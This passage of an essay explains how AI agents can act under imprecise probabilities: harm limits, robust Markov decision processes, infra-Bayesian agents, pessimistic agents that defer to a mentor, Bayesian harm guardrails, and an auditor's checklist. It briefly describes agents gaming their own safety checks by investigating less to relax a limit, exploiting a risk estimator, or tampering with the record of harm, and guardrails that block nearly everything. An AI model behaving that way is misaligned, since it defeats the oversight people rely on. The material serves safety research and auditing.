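Small increases in risk can also add up. If each act may raise each person's risk of death by up to one in a million, a single act could add 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, and a thousand acts could raise everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the total increase across people and acts. Chaotic effects need not exceed that limit. If mixing leaves each person's risk within one in a billion of the baseline, the expected number of deaths in the same population changes by at most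 eight.

An agent with a credal set should use the same distribution to compare a person's risk at the baseline with their risk if the agent acts, as maximality does with expected utilities. Both risks may range from 0.9% to 1.1%, but if they are equal under every distribution, the act causes no increase in risk.

The reply also depends on how much the agent knows. If it could predict exactly who would die, every risk would be 0 or 1. The act would then raise the risk of 79.2 million identifiable people from 0 to 1, and the limit would forbid it. No agent can make such predictions, but a limit that becomes stricter as forecasts improve could give a capable agent a reason to avoid making better ones. The limit is also hard to apply to people who will exist only if the agent acts, because they have no baseline risk.

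### Counting only foreseeable effects

James Lenman, whose argument about hidden consequences appeared earlier, thought that agents should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. But "foreseeable" is hard to define. If it meant "certain to happen", an agent would be free to take reckless risks.

A fixed probability threshold also fails. Suppose the agent ignores any harm with a probability below 1 in 1,000. It is then allowed to press a button that gives it a small benefit and has a 0.0009 chance of killing someone. It is still allowed to press the button if that same chance is of killing a million people, although the expected number of deaths is now 900. MacAskill and Mogensen use a case like this to argue that the threshold must depend on the size of the harm. But then the agent is again weighing harms by their probability, which is how the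 paralysis argument began. Nye adds that a life of ordinary acts is almost certain to cause some deaths, so the probability of causing a death over a lifetime would exceed any threshold.

Other versions exempt distant harms or harms to unknown victims. In Nye's example, a dictator will shoot five people unless the agent either shoots one other person or presses a button that sends machines to kill four strangers picked from a database. If only harm to known victims counts, the agent should press the button, even though this kills three more people than shooting one would. He makes the same point about distant harms with an example in which driving on a road kills four people through a long chain of mechanisms.

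The constraint could also be limited to intended harm. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) presents a suggestion by David O'Brien that draws on the *doctrine of double effect*, which treats harms that someone intends or uses as a means differently from harms they only foresee. People who drive to the shops do not intend the deaths that may follow, so they avoid paralysis. But the constraint would no longer forbid driving over one person on the way to rescue five. Nye objects that it would also rank running over four people on the way to deliver medicine above taking one person's organs, if either would save the same five patients.

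Under a better version, the agent checks whether its evidence gives it any reason to expect more harm from the act than from the baseline. This test excludes effects that are equally likely either way, but still covers distant victims and small chances of disaster. In practice, though, it compares risks and has the same drawbacks as the previous reply. An agent that counts only what it foresees could also relax its own limit by investigating less, so the designer has to specify how thoroughly it must investigate.

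### Comparing coarse features of the world

Finally, the agent can compare summaries such as the number of deaths or average life expectancy, without considering who dies. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos is a "red herring" in the paralysis argument partly because chaotic systems combine small-scale disorder with large-scale order. Comparing summaries relies on that large-scale order. Armstrong and Levinstein had also proposed describing the world coarsely when measuring an AI's impact.

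How well this works depends on the group's size. If deaths are independent and each person has a 1% risk, the numbers of deaths in two separate draws differ as follows.

| People in the group | Expected deaths | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 141 |
| 8 billion | 80 million | 12,600 |

For the whole world, the standard deviation is less than 0.02% of expected deaths, so an agent could keep to a limit of 0.1% without becoming paralysed. But that limit would allow it to cause up to 80,000 deaths. In a city of a million people, chance differences could easily hide 100 killings. Comparing expected deaths removes the chance differences, but the total still won't show whether the agent has killed one person and saved another.

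Dividing the world into smaller groups reveals more of these exchanges. If each group contains one person, comparing expected deaths is the same as comparing each person's risk. A designer can therefore use both methods, limiting the risk to each person whom the agent can predictably affect and using larger groups for more distant effects. The agent would then give less protection to individuals whose risks it cannot estimate separately, including most people who are not yet born.

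## Building the rules into an AI agent and checking the guarantee

An agent applies a limit on harm, like any rule for choosing among options, to the distributions in its credal set. If the true distribution p\* is in the set, then for every option a,

E_p\*(a) ≥ L(a),

because L(a) is the lowest expected utility over the whole set and p\* is one of its members. The same holds for a *policy*, a plan covering every situation the agent may meet. Γ-maximin picks the policy with the highest guarantee, but the inequality holds whichever rule the agent used.

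In the coin example, where the chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, option 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its guaranteed average payoff is 2.28. If the true chance of heads is 0.10, the average is only 2.10. Option 5 pays 2.35 either way, so an error about the coin can't reduce its payoff. Even when the chance of heads is inside the range, option 3's guarantee applies only to the average, and a single toss that lands tails pays 2.

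### Worst cases at every step

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards over many steps. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each distribution over the next state with a set, C(s, a). The highest value that the agent can guarantee from each state, V(s), satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

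V(s) = max over a of min over P in C(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

The ordinary Bellman equation has a single P and no minimum. To solve the robust version, the agent starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result as the new V. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If linear constraints describe the sets, the agent can find each minimum by solving a linear program.

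Suppose a machine can run hard or gently each month, a breakdown permanently ends its earnings, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the monthly chance of a breakdown is b, running hard forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9(1 − b)).

| Way of running | Monthly reward | Monthly chance of breakdown | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 35.7 | 69.0 |
| Gently | 6 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 50.8 | 55.0 |

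The robust agent runs the machine gently, so it gives up as much as 18 units if the chance of a breakdown from running it hard is really 0.05.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player game in which the agent picks the actions and an opponent, usually called "nature", picks the distributions. Nature need not be a real adversary.

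### The cost of rectangularity

The worst-case Bellman equation assumes that the distribution can be chosen separately at each state and step. This assumption, called rectangularity, can make the guarantee much weaker than the evidence warrants.

Suppose a ticket pays 10 if two tosses of the coin land heads and then tails. If the coin has one fixed chance of heads, p, the ticket pays with probability p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.28:

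0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016.

If p may change between tosses, nature can use 0.28 for the first toss and 0.70 for the second, and the probability falls to

0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084.

The ticket's lower expectation is therefore 2.016 with a fixed p and 0.84 with a changing one. An agent using Γ-maximin would prefer the ticket to a sure 1.5 only if p is fixed. The relative gap grows with the number of steps. For ten pairs of tosses that each land heads then tails, the two lowest probabilities differ by a factor of 2.4¹⁰, or about 6,300.

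The weaker guarantee is still valid, because the larger set includes every fixed p. But if p can change freely within its range, the agent can't learn anything about the next toss from earlier ones. Without rectangularity, the agent can learn p, but it can't solve the problem one state at a time, because the value of p that is worst for one state may not be worst for another.

Rectangularity suits things that can change between steps, such as how other drivers behave, but is wasteful for an unknown constant, such as the weight of a robot's arm.

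### Learning the sets themselves

An agent can learn what stays constant in its environment and allow the rest to vary. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this approach to *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees an outcome. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. On each round, the outcome may follow any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and which one it follows may depend on everything that has happened so far.

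One of Kosoy's examples is an agent that sets traffic lights on the roads from a neighborhood to a beach and to a cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant that the agent can learn. The split between beach and cinema can change daily for any reason, including the light settings. Kosoy notes that a small change in the settings might have a large effect on traffic because of chaotic dynamics, so the agent can't assume that similar settings give similar results.

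*Regret* here is how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. Kosoy's algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far, picks the one with the highest guarantee, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes no longer fit it. The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst about what nature will do under it.

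In the traffic example, regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward 0. The analysis requires that

- each credal set restricts only the expected value of the outcome,
- these restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities,
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it, and
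- a limited number of unknown parameters enter the equations linearly.

The second condition excludes hypotheses such as "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.4" when the agent sees only the reward. Kosoy found that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds.

Appel and Kosoy's later framework allows any convex sets. It assumes that the agent's class of models contains at least one true model, meaning one whose sets nature never leaves. Their main theorem limits the regret over T rounds to

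2T × D + A + 2Tδ.

D measures how much reward the agent must give up to tell the models apart, A limits how far its predictions overestimate its rewards, and δ is the probability that the limits on its prediction errors fail. For a finite class of models, one can construct a predictor for which A is at most √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). With δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

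The theorem also applies to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. The regret bound grows roughly as H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). To halve its average regret per episode, an agent needs about four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. The result assumes a cap on the expected reward still to come. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, so the result shows what an agent could learn from the data but doesn't give a practical way to learn it.

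An agent with low regret may still earn less than it could, because the benchmark is only a guaranteed amount. But several models in the class can be true at once, and if a precise model is true as well as a vague one, the agent earns about as much as the higher amount guaranteed under the precise model.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy and Appel also helped develop *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of worst-case decisions in which the agent's updates stay consistent with its original plan. Each member of the agent's set has a distribution and an *offset*, a number that records the value of branches the agent's observations have ruled out.

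The earlier example of a report about a hidden coin, in which dilation led a Γ-maximin agent to refuse a good bet, shows what the offset does. The bet was worth 5e − 2 after "agree" and 3 − 5e after "disagree", with e between 0.1 and 0.9 and each report having probability 0.5. After "agree", an infra-Bayesian agent that had planned to bet either way still counts the other branch:

- Betting is worth 0.5(5e − 2) + 0.5(3 − 5e) = 0.5 for every e.
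- Refusing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5(3 − 5e), which can be as low as −0.75.

The agent therefore bets, as it planned. Its choice is counterfactual in Huntley and Troffaes's sense, because it depends on a branch the agent can no longer reach.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. In one test, two arms pay 1 with probabilities that can change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it earns 0.3 less per round than the better arm would, while an agent that always pulled the first could earn 0.5 less. The Bayesian agents in this test were certain that the probabilities were at one corner of the allowed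 region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

A second test has two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward.

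| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most catastrophes when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, made no difference when the prior was right and most worlds were risky, and greatly reduced performance when most worlds were safe. Aryal and colleagues tested only problems with few hypotheses and no lasting states, so we can't yet infer much from the results about larger agents.

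### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent can also build its set from a Bayesian posterior. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed value β. It then picks the policy with the highest minimum value over the models it kept. This resembles Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, with β as the threshold.

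Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more than the agent can guarantee, and it always defers when its own guaranteed value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is one of the countably many models to which the agent gives positive probability, and that the mentor's policy is among the policies the agent considers. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches 0.

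Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. It also assumes that the agent's models include every one within certain limits on computation, and that a program can recognise E within related limits. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of a "doom" model that matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward.

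In the proof, the doom model predicts exactly as well as the truth until E happens, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays fixed until then. The chance that the truth's posterior ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the doom model will probably never leave the agent's set. Any action that would cause E then has a guaranteed value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

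The theorem is useful because nobody has to describe E in advance, but β must be very high. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, and at β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The theorem covers only first occurrences, so it no longer applies to E once the mentor has caused it. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events. Cohen and Hutter do not offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

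### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using plausible theories more narrowly, in a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Averaging over theories is not safe enough, because the true theory may be in the minority that predicts harm.

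The two main bounds on the probability of harm both assume that the true theory is one of countably many and has positive prior probability. The first also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories are equivalent. Under these assumptions, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the probability predicted by the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

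The second bound allows observations that depend on one another. The agent keeps a theory if the theory's posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept as the bound. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

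Suppose an agent has four theories about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average prediction is 0.038. With α = 0.1, the agent keeps only theories 1 and 2 and estimates the risk at 0.01, which is lower than the average. With α = 0.05, it also keeps theory 3, and the estimate is 0.2. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 0.9. If the true theory's prior was 0.2 and the designer wants 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below 0.01. None of the three values meets that requirement, though α = 0.01 is right at the limit.

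Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, deaths were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the simple average. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem.

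### How guarantees fail

The true distribution may be outside the set. With the coin, repeated tosses would soon reveal this. If the chance of heads is at least 0.28 on every toss, the probability of 10 or fewer heads in 100 tosses is below 1 in 10,000, even if the chance changes between tosses. Rare harms are harder to check. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent trials without harm. More data doesn't always help. Bengio and colleagues note that when none of the theories considered is true, the posterior can concentrate on those that best fit the observations, which may still be wrong about harm.

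A set can also be wrong because it leaves out how others respond to the agent. In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which holds 1 unit. If the agent assumes the closed box is equally likely to be full whichever choice it makes, taking both boxes is always worth 1 unit more, so maximality rejects taking only the closed box. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, agents that take only the closed box average 9 units and agents that take both average 2. Causal decision theorists still defend taking both, because the boxes are already filled. Aryal and colleagues' agent uses a separate set for each policy and takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

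Something may happen that the agent's model leaves out, such as a coin dealer refusing to pay. Sometimes every distribution gave the observed event probability 0, so the agent cannot update on it. More often, the agent mistakes the event for something familiar. A designer can add a state for "anything else", but must then invent a probability and a utility for it. If that state has a probability of up to 0.01 and a utility of −500, the guarantee for option 5 falls from 2.35 to −2.67.

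An agent can make irreversible mistakes while learning. Suppose it must press one of two unmarked switches, and one of them ends all future rewards. It can press the wrong one whatever method it uses, and later learning won't help. Cohen and Hutter cite such traps as the reason no regret bound can cover all environments. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust decision processes avoids traps by starting every episode afresh. Tests that reset the environment after each failure have the same limitation, since the average score can be high even if the agent made a mistake that would have ended a real deployment.

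Approximate optimisation causes two kinds of error. If the agent misses the best policy but computes the lower expectation of its chosen policy correctly, it loses some value and its guarantee still holds. If it misses the worst distribution, it overestimates the lower expectation, so the guarantee is false. In the machine example, an agent that checked only breakdown chances of 0.05 and 0.10 for running hard would calculate a guarantee of 52.6 and run the machine hard, when the correct guarantee is 35.7. Such errors add up over time. Overestimating the minimum by 0.1 at each step can inflate V by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 unit when γ is 0.9. An agent that searches for high guarantees will tend to find policies whose guarantees it has overestimated. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents that learn to exploit a risk estimator.

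Finally, the utility function may be wrong, in which case the guarantee applies to a quantity people don't care about. One sign of this is a growing gap between the agent's score and people's judgment of its results, but this sign is unreliable if the agent can influence their judgment. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data, so evidence can't distinguish them. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set, and if tampering counts as harm under the "harm occurred" theory, the guardrail can block it.

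### What an outsider can infer from behavior

An auditor may have only a record of what an agent has done. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (ICML 2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt ask how much such a record reveals about the agent's choices in new conditions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the conditions already observed.

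Many models may fit the same record, so the observer applies maximality to the set of models the agent might have and rules out any decision that maximality rejects. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision after someone fixes a variable that used to vary.

In the paper's medical example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure status. All of these patients do well under treatment 1, but only half of them, or 20% of all patients, do well under treatment 0. A second drug now gives everyone that status. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond, so the AI may expect anything from 40% to 100% of patients to do well with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. Treatment 1 could therefore do anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than treatment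 0, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

If 90% of patients already had that status, and those among them who did well made up 80% of all patients under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0, the ranges would be 80% to 90% and 30% to 40%. The observer could then rule out treatment 0. Records are therefore most useful when the new conditions were already common in them.

Bellot and colleagues also conclude that you can't tell from behavior alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. In the earlier trial with recovery rates of 80% and 50%, one agent might believe that the treatment harms nobody and another that it harms 20% of patients. Both would predict the trial results correctly, and both would give the treatment if they maximized the recovery rate.

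These limits apply even to a competent agent with one precise model. Bellot and colleagues note that the conclusions become weaker if the agent is only roughly competent. Knowing the agent's causal assumptions can make them stronger. An agent with a credal set would be even harder to predict, because the observer would also need to know its decision rule.

### Language models and unknown odds

Developers increasingly build agents on language models, which may not have an explicit credal set or decision rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several such models a choice between two urns, with the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do.

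Γ-maximin would recommend this choice, but making it is weak evidence that the models follow the rule. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of 0.5 in both urns is indifferent between them and could also choose the known one every time. The models may also have learned the usual answer from descriptions of Ellsberg's experiment. A better test would make the known urn slightly worse, with 24 winning balls out of 50, and offer separate bets on red and on black. An agent that preferred the known urn both times could not have a single probability for drawing red from the unknown one.

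The preference was also unstable. Steering two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, toward sadness made them less averse to the unknown urn. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. A designer who wants an agent to follow a particular rule should build it in rather than rely on such a preference.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. Write down the guaranteed value together with the credal set and the utility function behind it. Recompute the lower expectation with a separate solver, and look for distributions in the set that the agent did not check.
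2. Work out how wrong the set can be before the result is unacceptable. If the lowest acceptable value is 2.20, option 3 is safe only while the chance of heads is at least 0.20.
3. Test the set on data that its designer did not use, and check that there is enough data to detect the harms that matter.
4. Ask which unknowns can really change between steps. If the agent assumes rectangularity for a constant, compute the guarantee both ways.
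5. If the guarantee depends on a prior, ask what prior probability the true model could plausibly have. Then check that β or α is strict enough for the theorem to apply.
6. List the actions that nobody can undo. Find out who must approve them, and whether testing reset the environment after failures.
7. Introduce events that are missing from the agent's model, and see whether it stops, asks for help or carries on.
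8. Offer linked choices, such as Elga's two bets, and check whether the agent's separate answers add up to a policy it would have rejected.
9. Have people judge the cases in which the agent's own score was highest, since errors in the utility function are likely to show there.
10. For any limit on harm, ask for the baseline and the causal assumptions behind it. A record of good behavior can't replace them.
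11. Compare the agent with a less cautious one under ordinary conditions. A guardrail that blocks almost everything will also have a clean safety record.
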